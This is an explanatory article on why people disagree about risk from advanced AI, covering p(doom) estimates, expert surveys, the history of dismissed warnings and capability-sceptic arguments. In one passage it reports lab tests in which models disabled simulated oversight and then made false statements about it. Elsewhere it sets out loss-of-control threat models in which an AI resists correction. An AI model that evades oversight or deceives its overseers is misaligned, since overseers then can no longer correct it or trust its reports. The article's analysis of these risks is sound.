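# Who dismisses warnings about advanced AI, and why: researchers, the public and the evidence on changing views of risk

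## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

"AI risk" is a loose name for the harms that artificial intelligence might do, from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. The gravest of these worries is old. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the possibility that machines would escape human control. In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the AI company Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the post as evidence of what the AI companies' own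 staff believe. But the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

### The warning, and the other things people mean

In its simplest form, the warning is that AI may become better than people at most tasks, may pursue goals that nobody intended, and may then be hard to stop.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People find it difficult to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. An AI that does precisely what someone asked for may likewise do something awful. Almost any goal is also easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so an AI with the wrong goal would have a reason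 to resist correction. AI that does AI research could also produce better AI, which would do the research faster still, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. This might end in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could out-plan anyone who tried to switch it off.

The argument requires several things to go wrong together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for a loss of control: the AI is able to undermine human control, it is inclined to do so, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. The argument does not require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

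A small laboratory experiment gives an example of "propensity". Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but that its trainers had not intended. The experiment shows how an unintended goal can arise, but it provides very little evidence about whether a far more capable system would do anything dangerous with one. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. By September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) had pointed to agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, though it also held that doomsday was not yet possible.

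Many people who talk about AI risk have other dangers in mind. Bengio and colleagues also cover scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, unreliable answers, lost jobs and the weakening of people's judgement. Disinformation is a common worry too. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement by arguing that the greatest risks of a technology tend to come from the people who control it. On this view, concentrated power is one of the main dangers.

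None of these harms requires a machine with its own goals, but some could be enormous. Swoboda and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers easily got a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

Even the word "existential" is used in different ways. Existential risk usually means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, but Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use the word only for extinction. Someone who expects humanity to survive forever under machine rule is therefore predicting an existential catastrophe under the usual definition but not under theirs.

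### Two questions and four positions

Much of the disagreement about the gravest warning comes down to two questions. The capability question is whether AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by a given date. The catastrophe question is how likely a catastrophe is if AI does become that powerful and people deploy it. The overall risk is one answer multiplied by the other:

*risk by the date = chance that AI becomes that capable and people deploy it × chance of catastrophe if they do*

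The formula is a simplification, but it separates disputes that people routinely treat as one. Answers to the capability question depend heavily on the date, so someone could consistently say 2% for 2030 and 80% for 2100. The formula also leaves out disasters that weaker AI might help cause, such as an engineered pandemic. And the answers are not fully independent, since forecasters may give different risks for slow and for rapid progress.

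Bengio and colleagues attribute expert disagreement to much the same questions. Some experts doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities (the capability question), while others trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time (the catastrophe question).

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy clash over the catastrophe question in an exchange that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. LeCun holds that improving AI systems makes them safer and more controllable. Yampolskiy replies that a system able to modify itself can evade any guarantee, and that extinction allows no second chance. They could agree to the month on when superintelligence will arrive and be no closer on this. (Field's survey of experts found a similar split, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.)

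A **capability sceptic** is unworried mainly because they doubt that AI will soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A **deployment optimist** expects very capable AI but thinks that building and releasing it is manageable and worth the risk. **The worried** think AI is likely enough to become that powerful soon, and likely enough to cause a catastrophe if it does, that the combined probability alarms them. **AI risk scepticism** is the broader term for doubt about the risk, whatever the reason.

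Whether advanced AI is worth the risk is a judgement about its benefits as well as the odds of harm, so the odds alone can't settle it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, yet his company continues to build the technology.

A fourth group of critics thinks that extreme scenarios **distract from present harms**. Swoboda and colleagues find this view in a 2023 *Nature* editorial and in remarks by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) supports it by citing a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. In one, criminals used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to scam an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Because this view is about where attention should go, a person could hold it whether they put the risk of extinction at zero or at 5%.

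Swoboda and colleagues formally set out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Its main premise is that such talk has effects such as more hype, more investment and a bigger say for technology executives. They find no evidence that such talk increased investment. They say the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and that extra money could also pay for work on present harms. This seems a fair assessment of the argument as critics usually put it. But it does not rule out that talk of extinction takes up limited attention in newspapers and parliaments, so a more modest version of the complaint may be right.

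These labels describe why a person is or isn't worried about AI, not whether they are right. Some writers have mixed the two. Yampolskiy's typology in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), for example, moves quickly from "skeptics" to "deniers", a word that implies they are wrong.

The labels can also overlap. In a single post, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, expresses doubt on both questions and makes the complaint about distraction. He writes that machines are not superintelligent yet, though they presumably will be one day. He adds that even a superintelligence bent on taking over would not obviously annihilate the whole species, and that nobody has explained convincingly how it would. He also thinks that a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful.

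### Why different news should move different people

Suppose two hypothetical people both say that the risk of an AI catastrophe by some date is about 1%. The numbers in this example are made up to show the arithmetic.

| | Capability sceptic | Deployment optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 2% × 50% = 1% | 90% × 1.1% = about 1% |
| Both come to put capability at 90% | 90% × 50% = 45% | 90% × 1.1% = about 1% |
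| Instead, a failure of control raises the optimist's second factor tenfold, and the sceptic's as far as it can go | 2% × 100% = 2% | 90% × 11% = about 10% |

The two would give the same answer in a survey, but a run of startling progress should make the sceptic much more worried and leave the optimist's view unchanged, because the optimist expected it. A failure of control, such as an AI system evading its monitors and doing damage, should worry the optimist. The sceptic can nearly ignore it, because even if they became certain that powerful AI would be catastrophic, they would put the risk at only 2% as long as they still thought powerful AI was remote.

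A real incident can be evidence on both questions at once, because a system that breaks out of its restrictions has usually shown skill in doing so. People can also disagree about how much such an incident should change anyone's view, and the tenfold jump in the table is an assumption that no measurement supports.

The jump to 45% is not inevitable either. A sceptic who sees capable AI arrive may decide it is more manageable than expected and become an optimist. That could be reasonable, since existing systems give better evidence than imagined ones. But to get back to 1%, the sceptic has to cut the second factor from 50% to 1.1%, about 45-fold, and it is fair to ask what they learned that justifies so large a cut. The 50% may never have been a considered view, because people have little reason to think hard about the dangers of something they do not expect to happen.

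### What p(doom) can and cannot tell anyone

In conversation, people often reduce all of this to p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios and Shendruk collected some of these estimates: above zero for Sam Altman of OpenAI, around 20% for Elon Musk, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, more than 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.99% for Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave 10–20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is making a "wild guess".

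One weakness of the number is that the same 1% can rest on opposite beliefs, as the invented pair shows. Another is that "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, depending on the speaker. The original time frame can also be lost when a forecast is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk, while criticising the figure, restates it as a forecast for 2030.

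Shendruk's main and more basic objection is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has data on extinction by AI comparable to the data behind other forecasts. A forecast of rain is based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the policy conclusion in the title of their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

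They are right that these numbers are not measurements, but the same objection applies to low estimates, since a confident "effectively zero" is based on no better data than a confident 95%.

Some ways of asking about AI risk reveal more than a single probability does. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. Suppose someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. As many as four faces could have one, so a star is plausible to the degree 4/6. A probability estimate based on the visible faces would be 1/3. Lohn argues that with AI most of the faces are unseen, which a single probability does not show.

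The gaps between groups are large. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts), put it at 0.12%.

Lohn considers a similar gap, between probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001, and shows that even this need not reflect different evidence for catastrophe. He splits an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. He then calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N).

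- A sceptic with C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and ignorance of 0.5 arrives at 0.001.
- A worried person with C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and ignorance of 0.998 arrives at 0.25.

Both people see an equally weak case for catastrophe, but they differ in how much they think they know against it. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the real groups probably disagreed about the case for catastrophe as well. His method also requires experts to quantify what nobody knows. Still, it is better to ask sceptics what makes them confident that catastrophe won't happen than to ask them for a probability.

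### Dismissal and reasoned doubt

A low estimate of AI risk can come from either dismissal or reasoned doubt. To dismiss a warning is to set it aside without examining it. Someone with reasoned doubt has looked at the argument, knows the usual replies and still finds it weak.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes a debate as having layers, starting with the objections that jump to mind first, followed by the standard rejoinders, then the rejoinders to those, and so on. He says his own objections were in the first layer until recently. In a long conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone.

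The standard reply to the objection that machines don't want things is that their behaviour is what matters. Bengio and colleagues define deception and evasion of oversight by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming any inner experience. They also describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A sceptic can answer that such orders invite the behaviour, and that models in these tests usually fail in basic ways or get caught. Those are reasons for doubt, but saying only that machines don't want things is not, even if the sceptic's conclusion turns out to be correct.

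Gowers's account also shows that people can dismiss AI risk without being stupid. He had avoided the subject because he feared that taking it seriously would leave him with moral duties he did not want. He has since read up on it but remains too uncertain to argue for any position. People can also accept the risk with just as little thought, when they adopt a frightening number because someone eminent said it.

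Nobody can examine every warning, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not worry much about invasion by aliens. To choose which warnings to examine, the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Gowers reckons that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths. If the invented sceptic and optimist really believe the 1% they both profess, each has reason to keep examining the warning while believing it is probably wrong.

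## How did warnings about advanced AI come to be dismissed before 2022?

Warnings that machines might escape human control are nearly as old as the electronic computer, but few AI researchers worked on the problem before the 2010s. Their field had twice lost funding and reputation after promising too much, and many of them came to believe that serious scientists should avoid talking about human-level AI.

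### Early warnings, little research

Turing (1951) told a BBC radio audience in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that once machines could think, it would not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers program could already beat the man who wrote it. Wiener saw two dangers in more powerful learning machines. A machine may act faster than people can follow, so they realise too late that they should have switched it off. It may also do what its instructions reward instead of what its owners want. A bottle factory that maximises output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a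 machine that learned from a war game could win on points in a way that destroyed the nation. Wiener therefore urged people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they actually wanted.

He was already complaining that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in.

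In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program at IBM, accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). Samuel was something like an early deployment optimist. He expected computers to enter many domains that Wiener had thought closed to them, and he objected to people who blamed the machine for human failings. By Samuel's account, Wiener had been calm about automation in 1952 because he thought computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and he became worried once he expected more of them. Two decades without a disaster counted against anyone who had expected one soon, but they were a poor test of Wiener's argument, because he had said that the danger would grow as machines came to work at a higher level.

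The statistician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an "ultraintelligent" machine sets off recursive self-improvement. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the source of the often-quoted line that such a machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. Gizmodo points out that people who quote it usually leave out the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out Good's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000. *I. J. Good*, an entry in SuperintelligenceRecord's online catalogue of AI predictions, marks that forecast as a failure.

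In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) says that Good's idea remained theoretical and futuristic for more than half a century. Yet magazines and films publicized the danger. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he answered that there was "definitely" that danger if people weren't realistic. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes a decade in which people found thinking machines more threatening than promising, and films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus* showed computers turning on their makers.

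Not all computer scientists dismissed the idea. In about 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them in Britain and America. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not report how many answered. Still, disbelief alone does not explain why the field produced almost no work on the risk. Researchers probably had little to work on, because the programs of the day were too limited for their control to be a practical problem.

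### What the AI winters taught

Some of the field's leaders had meanwhile made extravagant predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. It took forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

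Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university science, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), described how the field looked "to a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he concluded that industrial automation and the computer modelling of brains had a future, but that the work meant to connect them, chiefly building general-purpose robots, had failed and that researchers would abandon it within 25 years.

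Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program plans by trying out sequences of actions, with ten options at each step, it has 100,000 sequences to consider for a five-step plan and 100 billion billion for a twenty-step plan. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore became too slow on real ones. Michie and the AI pioneer John McCarthy were among those who argued with Lighthill in a BBC television debate, but funders and other scientists lost faith in AI, both then and again in the late 1980s, in the two periods known as "AI winters".

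Lighthill disputed what AI could do, but if the general-purpose robot was a mirage, there was no reason to fear it. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, a magazine article about the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that slow progress during the AI winters made the old worries seem far-fetched.

Conitzer (2016) explains in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers wanted respect and learned from the AI winters to be careful. Many in machine learning stopped calling their work AI. Others kept the name but turned to narrow problems, such as scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope's observations. A typical AI course, including Conitzer's own, spent a little time on philosophical puzzles and then moved on to programs that play Connect Four. As a result, researchers came to avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype "at all costs".

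Ten years later Conitzer illustrated the point with a story about a 2017 meeting of academics, technology companies and futurists in Asilomar, California. A woman sat down beside him, and her greeting was to ask when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He recalled thinking, "Whoa, at least buy me a drink first!"

His is only one account, and he had some sympathy for the outsiders, since he held a grant from a programme that Elon Musk had funded to keep AI beneficial. Others noticed the same sensitivity. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) complained in *The Myth Of AI* that overpromising every few years had wrecked careers and start-ups, and he called this a widely shared criticism. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.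 Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

A simpler explanation for those votes than wounded pride is that AI researchers knew better than anyone how badly their programs worked. Conitzer himself says that they turned to narrow problems partly for technical reasons, and that most of them thought several components of general intelligence were still missing. He adds that most of the field dismissed the research that became deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI, until the few who stuck with it began to get impressive results.

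The AI winters were good reason to distrust confident forecasts of human-level AI, but since nobody had built such AI, they were no evidence of whether it would be safe.

### The argument comes back

In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, convened a panel to respond to worries that humans could lose control of computers. Its members said they were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists".

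Warnings about advanced AI reached a far larger audience in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI might exceed human abilities and how people might prepare. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates all publicly warned of the danger. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Many AI researchers signed it, which they could do without believing in an intelligence explosion because the letter called only for research.

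Much of the argument that followed was about whose opinion should count. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted people who were. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of eminent researchers who had themselves warned about the risk, though neither group's opinions could settle whether the warnings were justified.

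Researchers gave reasons for dismissing the warnings. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". He meant that a system can be very clever and still do nothing on its own initiative. This was a fair description of AI in 2015, but it gave little reassurance about later systems, because people who want work done have good reason to make AI autonomous. By 2026 Conitzer could list tool use and long stretches of coherent work among the abilities of the leading models.

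In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, dismissed worries about killer robots by comparing them to worries about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is very far off and that nothing useful can be done about it yet. Some people who worried about AI accepted the first claim. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. It argued for starting safety research anyway, on the grounds that the research would take several decades, as with climate change.

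Ng's joke also leaves out a difference in warning time. A Martian colony would fill up slowly and in plain sight, so people would have plenty of time to act. Good's argument casts doubt on whether they would have that much time with AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at the AAAI's conference in Phoenix in 2016. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. Oren Etzioni drew supportive laughter when he remarked that the talk contained no data, though he granted that this was unavoidable given the problem. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, compared the concern about AI to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking only of how to abuse it.

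The complaint about the invitation was a dismissal, since it was a reason not to listen. Dietterich asked a proper scientific question, and people worried about AI had no good answer to it in 2016. Conitzer thought Vardi had an excellent point, but that it implied both that some of the current fears would prove groundless and that there would be dangers nobody had yet thought of.

### Rutherford's moonshine

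The best-known reply to the dismissals came from Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell was answering Lanier, who had argued that AI is less a technology than a mythology with a quasi-religious "end of days". Lanier thought people should fear the device that does the damage, such as a cheap killer drone, and that it made little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm sent it.

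In "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014), Russell used an example from nuclear physics to argue that experts who call something impossible may turn out to be wrong within hours. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, described hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that would make it possible.

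Russell's story about Rutherford is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong to rule a technology out. Russell chose Rutherford because he was mistaken. People rarely tell stories about the eminent people who ruled a technology out and were right, and we can't tell how often such verdicts fail without counting them too. A fair count would also include the opposite mistake of expecting a technology too soon, which Simon, Minsky and Good all made about AI. The "hours" in the story are also a little misleading, because they measure only the time between Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea. Szilard didn't demonstrate the relevant reaction in uranium until March 1939, five and a half years later, though that was still not long to prepare for nuclear weapons.

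The story does show that a question isn't settled just because an expert says "never". Russell claimed little more than this. He wrote that none of it proved AI would be the end of the world, and that no proof was needed, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

Russell's argument was a mathematical version of Wiener's. Suppose a system's performance depends on several quantities, but its objective includes only some of them. In optimising that objective, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't limit them. For example, a car that minimises journey time, with no term for safety, will drive as fast as it can. If people care about one of the omitted quantities, a more capable optimiser makes the result worse. Russell added that a system connected to the internet could do irreversible harm. This partly answers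 Lanier, because a capable enough system might find devices to control by itself.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why engineers wouldn't notice a flawed objective and fix it, as they fix faults in cars. Russell's own proposal was fairly hopeful. He opposed regulating basic research and wanted AI researchers to treat alignment with human values as part of their ordinary work, as fusion researchers treat containment.

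### Two surveys and one set of answers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of expert opinion that they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and about how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be.

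In March 2016 the AAAI asked 193 of its fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf. The question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and it included Bostrom's definition of the term. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results.

| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 170 of about 550 (31%), including 29 of the 100 most-cited authors | 80 of 193 (41%) |
| Subject | Machine that can do most human jobs | Superintelligence |
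| When? | Median respondent: 50% chance by 2040 (most-cited authors: 2050) | Within 10 years 0%; in 10–25 years 7.5%; in more than 25 years 67.5%; never 25% |
| How dangerous? | Average 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (most-cited authors: 21%) | No question |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that superintelligence was likely to come in a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this was reason enough to study the risk. Etzioni published his survey results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Of his respondents, 92.5% said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come, and he regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

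Later that year, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had counted this as a lack of concern. They said Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that by his logic the world should ignore climate change too.

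They were right that the two sets of answers agree. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey typically gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050, and then even odds of superintelligence within another 30 years. Someone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016. (Etzioni's respondents also deserve some credit, since none of them expected superintelligence within ten years and the ten years have passed without it.)

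The 31% figure needs as much care as Etzioni's headline. It averages the answers of all respondents, two-thirds of whom came from the philosophy and general-intelligence conferences, which attract people with strong views about the subject. It also combines "on balance bad" outcomes with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" ones. For existential catastrophe alone, the average was 24% among the general-intelligence group and 8% among the most-cited authors. Dafoe and Russell also used the combined category when they wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad result. An average estimate of 8% for existential catastrophe is still remarkable from famous technical researchers, though only 29 of them answered.

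Nobody knows what the people who didn't answer Müller and Bostrom's survey thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire" and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away for the same reason, so they followed up with 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected AI later, but three people are too few to show much. Later surveys reached far more researchers but also left the views of non-respondents unknown.

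The two sides mostly disagreed about whether a danger that is probably decades away deserves work now, which neither survey measured. Etzioni thought the danger too remote to plan for. Bostrom's case never depended on its being near, and he even suspected that the survey's dates were too early. At the end of the exchange, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

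### Killer robots and a model "too dangerous to release"

The press had linked AI with fictional monsters for half a century. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein and the androids of science-fiction magazines. By 2016, Conitzer wrote, researchers who hoped to cut road deaths or improve health care were a bit frustrated to see "every other article" about AI illustrated with a picture from *The Terminator*. Even a BioEdge report on Etzioni's reassuring poll included the line "Skynet is not keen on those pesky humans", a reference to the computer network in the *Terminator* films.

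People who warned about advanced AI were partly to blame for being dismissed. Elon Musk, for example, said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Such imagery suggested a machine that wakes up and hates people, while their actual argument concerned a machine that competently pursues a badly chosen goal. Anyone who knew how the software worked could see that the first idea was silly, and many never considered the second. It is impossible to say how many, because the evidence consists of researchers' recollections and complaints.

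In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in fluent English. It withheld the largest version, warning that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. The company released smaller versions first and watched what people did with them. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

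Many researchers saw the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Outsiders could not check how good the model was without access to it, while newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. When the full version came out and little harm followed, GPT-2 became a standard example of a false alarm from the AI industry.

OpenAI had warned about spam and forgery, so the episode had little bearing on whether a far more capable system might escape control. An uneventful release would be expected if the danger had been exaggerated, but also if the delay had given people time to prepare, or if OpenAI had sensibly guarded against a harm that happened not to occur. Still, the suspicion was not unreasonable, because OpenAI did get a great deal of attention, whatever its motives.

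The suspicion continued after GPT-2. In November 2026 Conitzer was still being told that companies which warn about their own technology are "just hyping their products". He wonders whether any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do. The GPT-2 case suggests that such advertising might work, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful.

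## What do capability sceptics argue, and how have their predictions fared?

GPT-2 and its successors are language models, programs that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They write by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Capability sceptics have given several reasons for thinking that models that work this way will not become generally intelligent, however large they grow. Most of these reasons imply predictions, many of which had been tested by December 2026.

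### Parrots and walls

The best-known sceptical argument is that language models only recombine text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called them "stochastic parrots". They argued that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without access to the words' meaning. They also argued that readers supply the meaning themselves and mistake fluency for thought.

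Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two islanders send each other. The octopus can keep up the small talk for a long time. But when one islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

If this is right, models should do well on material that resembles their training text and badly on material that doesn't. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), using tasks such as decoding simple ciphers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had an accuracy of 51% when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the same rule decodes both.

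The result shows that training on next-word prediction leaves a lasting weakness, but not that it puts a fixed limit on what models can do. Even 13% is hard to reach by copying, since the model has probably never seen the unlikely sentences. Being able to follow a proof helps a model predict the next line, so training on prediction can produce abilities beyond the repetition that the word "parrot" implies. Companies now also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward them for being right, even when the right answer differs from what people usually write.

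Open mathematical problems are the hardest test of the parrot argument, because there is no known answer to copy. In September 2026 OpenAI published its models' apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take several years. A defender of the argument can say that the models only recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians mostly do the same, so if that counts as recombining text, it is a much smaller limitation than it sounded. How useful or dangerous the models are doesn't depend much on whether they understand anything.

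Marcus made a broader prediction in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that deep learning recognises patterns but doesn't reason, so it suits jobs where a rough answer will do and is a bad choice where even a rare mistake would be serious. AI companies were relying on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve steadily at predicting text as they get bigger and train on more data. Marcus replied that these laws were observations and might stop holding, and that predicting text better was not the same as understanding it. He wanted hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and variables as algebra does.

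Progress did not stall. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made an optimistic forecast about AI and mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the progress.

Marcus has a better claim to have been right about hybrids. The strongest systems write and run programs and use proof-checking software, both of which are symbolic. But language models learned to use these tools without being rebuilt around hand-written rules, which is a smaller change than he had said the field would need. Hybrids also shouldn't reassure anyone worried about risk, because a hybrid that can do the same work as a pure neural network is just as powerful.

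### Do small errors doom long answers?

Yann LeCun's argument is the most mathematical. On a slide for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

*P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ*

If the error rate *e* is 1% per token, an answer has a 37% chance of being correct after 100 tokens and a 0.004% chance after 1,000. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at that rate, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%. Better models therefore only postpone the failure. LeCun also calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide.

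The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it describes a real system only if the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun granted in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption.

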